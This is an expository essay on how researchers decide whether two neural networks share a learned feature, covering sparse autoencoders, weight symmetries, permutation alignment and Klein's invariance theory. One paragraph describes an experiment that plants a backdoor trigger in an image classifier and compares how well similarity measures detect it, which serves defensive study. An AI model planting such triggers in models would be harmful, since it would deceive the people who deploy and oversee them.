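# Matching learned features across neural networks by what they leave unchanged

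## What would it mean for two networks to share a feature?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, not a programmer, produces the rules it follows by starting from random numbers and adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good enough. Two networks that perform equally well can be quite different inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, find structures in one network and want to know whether the same structures exist in another. To answer that, they first need to define what makes two structures the same.

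### A network for two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, and the task of network A is to report how much they differ. A has one layer of two units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the two brightnesses by fixed numbers, its weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU operation):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  output = h₁ + h₂

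For brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.2, the units give 0.7 and 0, and the output is 0.7. A unit's activation is the number it gives for an input. A layer's activations form a vector, here (0.7, 0), and the vectors for a set of inputs make up the layer's representation of that set. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a representation as a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

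The random numbers from which training starts depend on a seed. Network B, with the same task and a different seed, might end up like this:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₂ − 2x₁),  h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂),  output = ½h₁ + ½h₂

For the same two pixels, B has activations (0, 1.4) and also outputs 0.7. The two networks agree on every possible input but have no weight in common. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and two seeds normally give networks that agree on most inputs rather than all. But even this small example raises the question of whether B contains what A's first unit contains.

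### Function, direction and label

A's first unit measures how much brighter the left pixel is than the right, and B's second unit measures the same thing on a scale twice as large. Up to scale, both units compute the same function of the input, max(0, x₁ − x₂), even though it sits in a different place in each network. For comparing networks, a feature is a function from inputs to numbers that someone can read from the activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an influential essay on image classifiers, gives nearly the same definition in its glossary, "a scalar function of the input", where a scalar is a single number.

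The function has a carrier in the network, which in the simplest case is one unit. More generally, the carrier is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. For instance, A's total difference h₁ + h₂ lies along the direction (1, 1). People usually also give the feature a label, such as "left side brighter".

Writers in the field often conflate these. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects called "features", including single neurons (units) and components of larger circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain the confusion using a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw between the vehicle of a representation (the internal item that does the representing) and its content (what it represents). The direction is a vehicle. The function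 falls between the two, since it records which numbers come out for which inputs, regardless of what the numbers are taken to represent. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses separate symbols for the "feature vector", which is the direction, and the "feature activation", which is the value on a given input.

Labels are the least reliable of the three. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found three features in a small language model that all fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One fired more on letters, another more on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text. "Base64" is a fair label for each, but they are three different functions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) borrows a stricter standard from Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a human concept only if it activates on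 instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction.

A serious objection to defining features as functions is that the definition is too broad. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture, yet all of them are functions of the input. The paper considers restricting features to properties that humans understand, but this could exclude properties humans have yet to discover. It tentatively favors defining features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition it calls slightly circular. That definition may suit other purposes, but it is awkward for matching because it makes recurrence across networks part of what a feature is, when whether features recur is the question being studied.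 The broad definition leaves that question open, though it also counts some odd functions as features.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Features often can't be matched unit by unit, because one unit may carry several of them. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

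One explanation is superposition, in which the layer encodes more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours, but this does little harm when features are rarely active.

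Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

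Comparing units means comparing mixtures of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two networks may carry the same list of feature values f through different matrices, h = Wf and h′ = W′f. Their raw activations can then look less alike than those of networks that share only some of their features, which is why researchers are interested in recovering the features before comparing networks.

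The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c),  ĥ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices and b and c are constant vectors, all of which the SAE learns. The list z is the sparse code, "sparse" because training pushes most of its entries to zero on any given input. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is b plus a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises

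‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, weighted by λ. Designers usually fix the columns of D at length one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could shrink every entry of z and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making z any sparser.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors and tried dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, but mostly analyzed one of 4,096. An SAE separates a feature's function, direction and label fairly cleanly. The function is an entry of z, which takes a numerical value for each input. The direction is the matching column of D. A person or another model adds the label afterwards by looking at the inputs that produce the highest values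 and proposing a description. SAEs with different seeds can learn substantially different dictionaries from the same data, so it is unclear whether any one dictionary is the right one.

### Invariance and equivariance

A function from inputs to numbers has a profile of indifference. Add 0.1 to both pixels in the example above and the output of network A stays at 0.7. Write g for a change to the input and gx for the input after the change. A feature f is invariant under g if

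f(gx) = f(x)

for every input x. Swapping the two pixels also leaves A's output alone, but the layer underneath does react: its activations go from (0.7, 0) to (0, 0.7). They change in a lawful way, and the name for this is equivariance:

f(gx) = ψ(g)f(x)

Here f may be a whole vector of activations, and ψ(g) is the change to the activations that corresponds to the change g in the input. In the two-pixel case, ψ(g) swaps the two units. Invariance is the special case in which ψ(g) leaves the activations unchanged.

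InceptionV1, a trained image classifier, offers a less artificial example. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of ten units in this network that detect the same curve in ten orientations. When the image is rotated by a tenth of a turn, each detector takes on approximately the value its neighbour had before, so the family is equivariant under rotation. Later units combine curve detectors into a circle detector, whose activation stays roughly the same however the image is rotated.

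### Four candidates for "the same feature"

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that a curve detector detects curves. Three concern what makes the unit fire: images optimised to excite it, photographs that excite it, and synthetic curves. The fourth is that when those photographs are rotated, the detector responds less and the next detector responds more. Two more concern the weights, from which the researchers worked out a procedure for detecting curves that they then rebuilt by hand. The last is about how later units use the detector. All this evidence comes from one network. To decide whether two networks share a feature, we have to choose what must match, and the candidates are weights, responses, invariances and effects.

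Having matching weights is the strictest criterion for sharing a feature. Networks A and B don't meet it, but it would be strange to conclude that they share nothing, since they do the same arithmetic up to order and scale. Such cases are common because of symmetries in the weights.

For two features to agree in their responses, they only need to take similar values on the same inputs. Bricken and colleagues list each feature's values over a fixed set of data and correlate the lists from the two networks. This is easy to compute and doesn't use the weights, but the result depends on which inputs the data includes. Olah and colleagues imagine a detector of fur texture in one network and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies in another. Their values might correlate on ordinary photographs, and the difference would show only if the data included something like a fur rug or a hairless dog.

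A fur detector and a dog detector can ignore different changes to the input, which suggests comparing features by their invariances. A level set contains all the inputs to which a feature gives the same value, and two features have the same invariances when they have the same level sets. This criterion is looser than matching responses in one respect, because |x₁ − x₂| and (x₁ − x₂)² give different values but ignore exactly the same changes. It can also be stricter, because a tester can choose changes that never occur in the data. Two features with equal values on every possible input would also have the same invariances, but nobody tests every possible input.

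The remaining candidate is that two networks share a feature when it has the same effect on their behaviour. Suppose a third network has A's first unit, but with an output weight of zero. The unit responds just as it does in A but contributes nothing to the output. Barez and colleagues would not count it as a feature, since they require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it. In trained models, features with similar responses can also seem to have different effects. Bricken and colleagues report two features, from two networks, whose activations correlated at 0.98 while their weights on the output vocabulary correlated negatively, although both strongly promoted the one token that mattered, a full stop. The effects compared must be those of the features themselves. Similar behaviour by two whole networks is little evidence of a shared feature because,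 as Klabunde and colleagues note, similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations.

### Why it matters, and the universality hypothesis

Interpreting a network takes a long time, and models get replaced, so an explanation of one network is more useful if it also holds for the next. The same is true of a monitor, which tracks a feature's value while the network runs and raises an alarm when needed, and of a steering direction, a vector added to the activations to push behaviour one way. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes steering vectors for the language of a reply that transferred from a smaller Gemma model to a larger one, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from smaller ones. For a monitor, the features in the two networks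 need to respond to inputs in the same way, including unusual inputs, whereas for steering they need to have the same effects. An explanation of the mechanism may require a match in something closer to the weights.

The modern discussion starts from the claim in *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," where a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. This is the universality hypothesis, which earlier work had called convergent learning. Olah and colleagues presented it as the third of three deliberately speculative claims, modelled on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. They had seen curve detectors, and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in four families of image classifier: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19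 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence anecdotal and wrote that a proper test would characterise several features and then show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form across many models.

They also wrote that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue visual features in something like a periodic table. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of socially important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

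## Why does comparing weights fail?

The most direct test of universality, lining up the weights of two networks and looking for the same numbers, can fail merely because the units differ in order and scale, as in networks A and B.

### One function, many sets of weights

A and B are almost too tidy to show what is going on, so take a third network whose weights are less symmetrical:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂),  output = 4h₁ + h₂

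For brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.2, the units give 0.7 and 1.3, and the output is 4.1. Now swap the units, moving each outgoing weight along with its unit:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  output = h₁ + 4h₂

The output is still 4.1, since the order of a sum doesn't matter. Next, double the second unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂),  output = h₁ + 2h₂

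The activations are now 1.3 and 1.4, and the output is 1.3 + 2.8 = 4.1 again. The output stays the same for every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive. The equation fails for negative c because ReLU keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero.

The six weights of the first version are (1, −1, 1, 2, 4, 1), and those of the last are (1, 2, 2, −2, 1, 2). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles, is 0.14. The distance between them is 6, and increasing the scaling factor can make it arbitrarily large. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to distrust distances between weights.

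A layer of n units has n! orderings, which for 512 units is about 10¹¹⁶⁶. These counts multiply across layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a total of about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, an image classifier, compared with at most 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

Training can reduce the freedom to rescale the weights. Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 24 for the first version above and 18 for the last, so weight decay favors the last. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum, so weight decay doesn't favor any particular order.

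### Which changes an activation function permits

ReLU is one of several activation functions, the operations that a layer applies to each unit's total. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out what freedom each of them leaves. Let z be the vector of totals and σ the activation function. An invertible matrix A, which may mix the totals in any way, is a permitted change if some invertible matrix B has the same effect after σ as A has before it:

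σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

We can then apply A to the layer's incoming weights and biases and cancel its effect by applying the inverse of B to the outgoing weights. The matrices A for which this works form a group, which Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group of σ.

| Activation function | Permitted changes |
|---|---|
| None, σ(z) = z | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reorder the units; multiply each by a positive number |
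| Sigmoid, GELU | Reorder the units |
| Power, σ(z) = zᵈ | Reorder the units; multiply each by any number except zero |

The ReLU row doesn't include rotations because B can't always compensate for them. For example, ReLU turns the totals (1, −1) and (1, −2) both into (1, 0). If they are first rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise, they become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. B would therefore have to send (1, 0) to both (1, 1) and (2, 1), which is impossible.

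ReLU favours single units in that a permitted change can only leave the direction of one unit, (1, 0), where it is or move it onto the direction of another, (0, 1). But it can tilt a mixed direction such as (1, 1) to infinitely many others, such as (1, 2) and (1, 3). Godfrey and colleagues proved that, up to sign, the unit axes are the only directions that belong to a finite set which every permitted change maps onto itself.

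They suggest that this may justify interpreting units one at a time. To test the idea, they rotated the activations of image classifiers and counted how many of the resulting coordinates matched a human concept. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also lacks that ReLU. However, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable coordinates before rotation. A favoured axis can also represent more than one feature, as polysemantic neurons show.

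### The residual stream has no favoured axes

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, allow rotation in one place, the residual stream. This is a long vector that each block of the transformer reads from and adds its result back into. No activation function acts on the stream itself, but a normalisation step rescales it before a block reads it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the division doesn't prevent it. The gains would, because they belong to particular coordinates, but folding them into the weights that come next and setting them all to one removes the problem.

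Leaving the division aside, write a block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x). Let Q be a rotation, with Qᵀ as its inverse. Replace the stream x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ, and W_out by QW_out. The two rotations cancel on the way into the block, so σ receives the same totals as before, and the block writes QF(x). The new stream is

Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))

which is the old one, rotated. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this derivation, and *ARO* (2026) adds the condition that the input embeddings, every layer and the output head must all share the same Q. Engineers already exploit this freedom: the method in *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models so that they can run on four-bit numbers.

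Another kind of normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical check with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Rotating, normalising and rotating back changed the result of RMSNorm by less than two parts in a million, and that of LayerNorm by an amount of order one. Engineers can avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights.

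A transformer has different symmetries in different places. Inside a block, the GELU units can only be reordered. In the basic form of attention, the operation that lets one word draw on another, the score for two words is a product (W_Q x)·(W_K y). Applying any invertible matrix M to W_Q and its inverse transpose to W_K leaves this score unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) ranks these symmetries by generality, from reorderings to arbitrary invertible maps.

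As a result, coordinate 17 of the residual stream in one model has no special relation to coordinate 17 in another. The raw angle between two SAE directions from different models isn't meaningful either. Researchers have measured how close the residual streams of the Pythia language models come to being rotations of each other.

### Putting the units back in order

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, putting the units in the same order should make the weights comparable. We can check this by averaging the weights. The first two versions of the network above compute the same function, but their average has two identical units, ReLU(x₁ + ½x₂), each with an outgoing weight of 2.5. For the same two pixels, the averaged network outputs 5.0 instead of 4.1. If we undo the swap before averaging, we get the original network back.

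Ainsworth and colleagues tried this on separately trained networks, with three ways of choosing the order:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and picks the reordering that brings their activations closest together. This is a standard assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist.
- Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering that makes the two sets of weights most alike. Reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, which makes the exact problem intractable, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds or minutes.
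- The third method trains the reordering itself, so as to lower the loss of the averaged network. It worked best and cost by far the most.

The measure of success was the loss barrier, the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights minus the average loss at the ends. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, weight matching did so for ResNets much wider than usual but not for those of ordinary width. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, the barrier fell by 67%. The failures are hard to interpret because the search may have missed a good ordering, or none may exist.

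The successes are also weaker evidence than they seemed in 2022, because networks can merge well without any pairing of similar units. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) connected sufficiently wide networks by a low-loss straight line with no reordering, provided they rescaled the outputs afterwards. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (November 2026) did reorder the units, but not to pair similar ones. Under their ideal ordering, each network's weights map the other network's activations to zero, so the merged network can run both computations side by side. By adding weights after such a reordering, they merged a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing.

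Pairing units one to one also assumes that both networks have the same number of copies of each unit. But in the example above, we could replace the unit with outgoing weight 4 by two identical units with outgoing weights 1 and 3 without changing the function. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, looked for such duplicates within single networks. Their algorithm, iterative feature merging, finds the two units in a layer whose incoming and outgoing weights are most alike, adds the incoming weights, averages the outgoing ones, and repeats. In VGG16, an image classifier, it removed 77% of the parameters on CIFAR-10 while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.8%. On ImageNet it could remove only about 5% from VGG networks and 10% from ResNet50, so duplication on this scale may occur only in networks that are too large for their task.

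### What alignment leaves over

Godfrey and colleagues measured how much of the difference between seeds the exact symmetries of ReLU can explain. They fed the early layers of one small image classifier into the later layers of another, through a map that could only reorder and rescale units. Accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. Letting the map also mix units nearly eliminated the drop. So reordering and rescaling explain much of the difference, but one network's units are not just the other's reordered and rescaled.

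Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, examined the remainder more closely. "Gauge" is a physicist's term for a choice of coordinates that makes no difference to anything observable. They trained five networks on MNIST from different seeds, until the activations for each digit had drawn together into a tight cluster. For each pair they found the rotation Q that brought the last hidden layer of the donor network B closest to that of the recipient A, by minimising

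‖X_B Q − X_A‖

where each row of X_B and X_A holds a network's activations for one image, after subtraction of the average. They then rewrote B's output layer in A's coordinates and applied it to A's activations. If the two networks had differed only by a rotation, B's output layer would have given the outputs that A's own layer gives. Instead the relative error was about 13% for the first three seeds, and up to 19% for some pairs among all five.

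The fit left much of Q undetermined because the activations occupied only about 50 of the layer's 512 dimensions. Truong and Phan varied the undetermined part at random and the outputs didn't change, so that part could not be the source of the error. They also tested whether the remaining differences were characteristic of the donor. For each pair, they recorded the average outputs for each digit, subtracted the average over all the donors for that recipient, and tried to recognise the donor from a fresh set of images. They were right for all 20 ordered pairs (p = 1/120, the lowest possible value with five networks). Before the subtraction, the records of different donors were nearly identical, so the differences were small but consistent.

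Some of the 13% error may reflect a difference in coordinates rather than mechanism. A rotation can reorder units but can't rescale them one by one, and these were ReLU layers, where rescaling changes nothing of substance. Truong and Phan claim only to have ruled out the ambiguity they measured. They tested one small architecture on an easy task, and they did not transplant anything from one network to another to see whether the differences matter there.

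### A comparison of weights that works

All this tells against comparing raw weights. It doesn't rule out computing something from the weights that the symmetries leave alone, and Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, do exactly that for a special class of networks. Their networks have no ReLU. Each hidden unit instead multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so the output is a polynomial. For example, one network might have a single unit

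h = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂),  output = h

while another has two:

h₁ = x₁·x₁,  h₂ = x₂·x₂,  output = h₁ − h₂

Reordering units cannot match one unit with two, but multiplying out the brackets shows that both networks compute x₁² − x₂². Both have coefficients 1, 0 and −1 for x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and two polynomials agree on every input exactly when their coefficients agree.

Tensor similarity is essentially the cosine similarity between two such sets of coefficients. For a whole network, the coefficients form a large multidimensional table, or tensor. The similarity equals 1 if and only if the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. Deep networks have far too many coefficients to write out, so the algorithm works through the layers one at a time without building the full table. The version used in the experiments weights the coefficients so that the score reflects how well the outputs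 agree, on average, over inputs drawn from a bell curve. It needs no data, but the bell curve determines which inputs count most.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then planted a backdoor by teaching it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. The backdoor worked 96% of the time and left accuracy on ordinary images intact. They scored each measure by how sharply it separated the network before the attack from the network after it. Comparing outputs on ordinary images scored 0.09, and comparing raw weights scored 0.15. Tensor similarity scored 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this requires knowing about the diamond in advance.

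Most of the experiments, including one on modular addition, compare stages of a single training run rather than separately trained networks. In one that compares networks with different seeds, the researchers used the change in one network's coefficients when it learned the digit 9 to identify the stages at which the other network had learned that digit.

The method does not work on the networks that most people want to interpret, because ReLU, GELU and the usual form of attention are not polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that current networks do not seem to allow any measure that is at once independent of data, unaffected by symmetries and practical to compute. Their largest test used a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. They argue that polynomial networks perform nearly as well as standard ones and that developers could adopt them. For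 standard transformers, *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* (Wang and Wang, 2026) offers algorithms for recognising functionally equivalent models, a narrower task than grading how similar two different models are.

### Coordinates and mechanism

The two polynomial networks get a perfect score, yet they work differently. The second computes x₁² as an intermediate step. Nobody could recover x₁² from the first network's hidden layer, which contains only the number x₁² − x₂². If a feature is a function that someone can read from the activations, the second network has a feature that the first lacks, and a measure of the overall function can't detect this. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe their score as a check for identical internal logic, but they prove results only about inputs and outputs. Learning about the steps in between would require applying the measure to parts of the network.

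Chen and colleagues define two networks' features as functionally equivalent if every layer has an invertible map from the first network's activations to the second's, and if mapping the activations and then applying the second network's next layer gives the same result as applying the first network's next layer and then mapping. Swapping units, rescaling ReLU units and rotating a residual stream all meet this definition, so they are only changes of coordinates. The two polynomial networks do not meet it. The definition is slightly too strict, because it also counts a network with a duplicated unit as different from the same network without the duplicate, which is a trivial difference. Merging duplicate units first fixes this.

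Trained networks satisfy such a definition only approximately, and how similar two networks appear depends on which maps we allow. The classifiers that Godfrey and colleagues compared are noticeably different if we allow only reordering and rescaling at a ReLU layer, but nearly the same if we allow any linear map. Even then, the work may be divided among their units quite differently.

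## What is kinship by constancy under variation?

Nineteenth-century geometers had to decide which differences between two drawings matter, a choice much like deciding which maps to allow between two networks. Their solution made precise the idea that things are akin when they stay constant under the same variations.

### Four kinships between figures

August Ferdinand Möbius, a German mathematician, set out four ways for figures to be related in his 1827 book *Der barycentrische Calcul*. He called them Verwandtschaften, which is also the German word for family relationships. Baltus (2023), in *Geometric Transformations, 1800–1855*, describes the book as the first overview of geometric transformations. Each kinship allows every change that the one before it allows, and some more:

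| Kinship | Changes allowed | What stays the same | Figures akin to a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Moving, turning, reflecting | Lengths and angles | Circles of the same size |
| Similarity | Also enlarging and shrinking | Angles and ratios of lengths | All circles |
| Affinity | Also stretching and slanting | Parallel lines; ratios of lengths along a line | Also ellipses |
| Collineation | Also projecting, as in perspective | Straight lines; cross-ratios | Also parabolas and hyperbolas |

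Möbius introduced the collineation, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. A slide projector pointed at a wall from an angle produces one. Möbius showed that we know a collineation completely once we know where it sends four points, no three of them on a line. A collineation can send those points to any other four that meet the same condition, so under collineation the corners of a square are akin to the corners of any other quadrilateral.

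It may seem that nothing numerical could survive so much freedom, but one quantity does. For four points A, B, C and D on a line, the cross-ratio is

(AC × BD) / (BC × AD)

If the points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the cross-ratio is (2 × 2)/(1 × 3), or 4/3. The projection that sends each position x to 1/(1 + x) moves the points to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. B used to lie halfway between A and C, and now AB is three times as long as BC, but the cross-ratio is still 4/3.

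### Klein's groups

Felix Klein turned these examples into a general principle in 1872, in *A Comparative Review of Recent Researches in Geometry*, a pamphlet he wrote when he joined the University of Erlangen. Its central idea is the transformation group. A set of transformations is a group if doing one after another always gives a transformation in the set, and if the set also contains an inverse for each transformation, which undoes it. Klein at first took the second condition for granted and added it twenty years later in a footnote to the English translation.

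Kinship depends on both conditions. Two figures are akin if some transformation in the group carries one to the other. Every figure is akin to itself, because a transformation followed by its inverse leaves the figure where it was. If A is akin to B, then B is akin to A, by the inverse. If A is akin to B and B to C, then A is akin to C, because we can do one transformation after the other. Kinship is therefore an equivalence relation, which sorts the figures into classes so that each figure belongs to exactly one. This fails without the first condition. If we allow only turns of ten degrees or less, a drawing is akin to its copy turned by eight degrees, and that copy is akin to one turned by sixteen, but the original drawing is not akin to the last copy.

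Klein defined a geometry as the study of the properties that a chosen group of transformations leaves unchanged. Ordinary geometry uses the principal group, which contains movements, reflections and changes of size. A larger group leaves fewer properties unchanged. Klein compared this to a chemist isolating the constituents of a compound by applying stronger and stronger reagents (Hassan 2007, *Cassirer and structuralism of perception*). But he called the choice of group "quite arbitrary", and the resulting geometries are in this sense of equal value.

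A property that a large group of transformations doesn't preserve may be preserved by those that leave some figure fixed. Affinities, for instance, don't generally preserve length, but the only ones that leave a given circle in place are rotations about its centre and reflections in lines through it, and these do preserve length. Klein's principle was that studying figures together with a fixed one under the larger group is the same as studying them alone under the smaller group that leaves the fixed one in place. In a network, the later layers can serve as the fixed figure. Many maps of a layer's activations lose no information, but if the later layers stay as they are, only a few of those maps leave the output unchanged.

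Klein also explained how a geometry transfers from one space to another. If T is an invertible map from the first space to the second, then every transformation g of the first corresponds to a transformation of the second:

g′ = T g T⁻¹

The map T g T⁻¹ goes back to the first space, applies g, and returns to the second. Every property that the first group preserves then has a counterpart that the second preserves. Klein's example pairs the points of a straight line with the points of a conic, such as an ellipse, so that every theorem about one is a theorem about the other. The two-pixel networks A and B are a simpler example. The map T(a, b) = (2b, 2a) carries A's activations (0.7, 0) to B's activations (0, 1.4). Swapping the pixels swaps A's two units, and if g is this swap, T g T⁻¹ swaps B's two units. So the activations of the two networks change in corresponding ways.

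### From geometry to perception

Ernst Cassirer, a German philosopher in the tradition of Kant, applied Klein's idea to perception in an essay that appeared in French in 1938 and in English as *The concept of group and the theory of perception* (1944). His evidence was perceptual constancy, a term from psychology. *Ernst Cassirer y la objetividad perceptual* (Peláez, 2024) gives everyday examples. A coin looks round from the side, although its image on the retina is an ellipse. A plain cup looks the same colour all over, although one side is in shadow. Two telephone poles look equally tall when one is a metre away and the other a hundred.

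Cassirer took another example from the psychologist Christian von Ehrenfels. A melody remains the same melody when it is played in a different key. The two performances may have no notes in common, but they share the same pattern of intervals. Two networks that have no weight or unit in common are in a similar situation.

Cassirer concluded that perceivers arrive at an object by finding what stays constant while their impressions change, rather than simply receiving it from the senses. He thought that geometers do the same thing more rigorously. Even the requirement that transformations have inverses has a counterpart in perception. Cassirer discusses the mathematician Henri Poincaré's question of how we can tell, from changing impressions alone, that an object has moved rather than altered. Poincaré answered that if it has moved, we can restore the original impression by moving our own bodies.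 If a leaf has turned from green to brown, moving won't restore our impression of green.

This account of perception continued a theory of concepts that Cassirer had published in 1910. Peláez explains that for Cassirer, the concept of metal works like a mathematical function with variables for colour, hardness and density, because every metal has some colour, some hardness and some density. A rule unites the different metals, and that rule is not itself another property they share. On the traditional theory, by contrast, people form the concept by comparing metals and keeping only what they have in common, so the particular colours and densities drop out.

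### Concepts in machine learning

In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) connects this tradition with modern techniques and distinguishes four approaches to concepts. The four include abstractionism, the traditional theory that Cassirer rejected. Early medical expert systems put it into practice in their hierarchies of terms. One complaint against it is that it allows almost anything to be a concept, such as "red juicy food", which covers cherries and raw meat.

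The similarity approach instead treats a concept as a cluster of points in a space, like the space of a language model's word vectors, where words with related meanings lie close together. Paul Churchland later defended such an approach against Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore as a way to compare concepts between people. Similarity depends on which properties we measure and how we weight them. Otsuka also notes that it need not be transitive, since a person may resemble both their maternal grandfather and their paternal grandmother when the two grandparents don't resemble each other.

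In the functional approach, which comes from Cassirer's 1910 theory and its predecessors, a concept picks out the inputs for which some function has certain values. In Otsuka's example, a function maps each food to its calories, fibre and protein, and the healthy foods are those it maps into a certain region. When the region is a single value, the healthy foods form a level set of the function.

The invariance approach, which Otsuka traces to Cassirer's essay, identifies a concept by the ways things can change while still falling under it. Convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier, apply the same small detectors all over an image and pool the results. This makes their response invariant under shifts of position, so they can recognise a face wherever it appears. But an adequate representation should also register some changes, such as a change in where the face is looking,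 which requires it to be equivariant.

Otsuka also describes a 2018 proposal by Higgins and colleagues to use transformations to separate features. Suppose the possible changes to an input split into independent kinds G₁, G₂ and so on. A representation is disentangled if it splits into matching parts Z₁, Z₂ and so on, with each kind of change affecting only its own part. If a change in hair length also alters the part for hair colour, the representation is entangled. In principle, one could then match parts of two networks by which changes affect them, wherever those parts lie. This requires listing the changes. Shifts and rotations are easy to write down, but Otsuka concedes that doing this for everything a concept covers would be difficult and perhaps not feasible.

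### Kinship without anything in common

A different account of kinship developed from botany. In *The Metamorphosis of Plants* (1790), Johann Wolfgang von Goethe argued that the organs of a plant are all modifications of one basic organ, the leaf. Coliva (2025), in *Morphology, Knowledge and understanding*, uses the example of the stamen, the part of a flower that carries pollen. A stamen looks little like an ordinary leaf, but if we lay out the intermediate forms in order, each looks much like the next, and we can see the connection.

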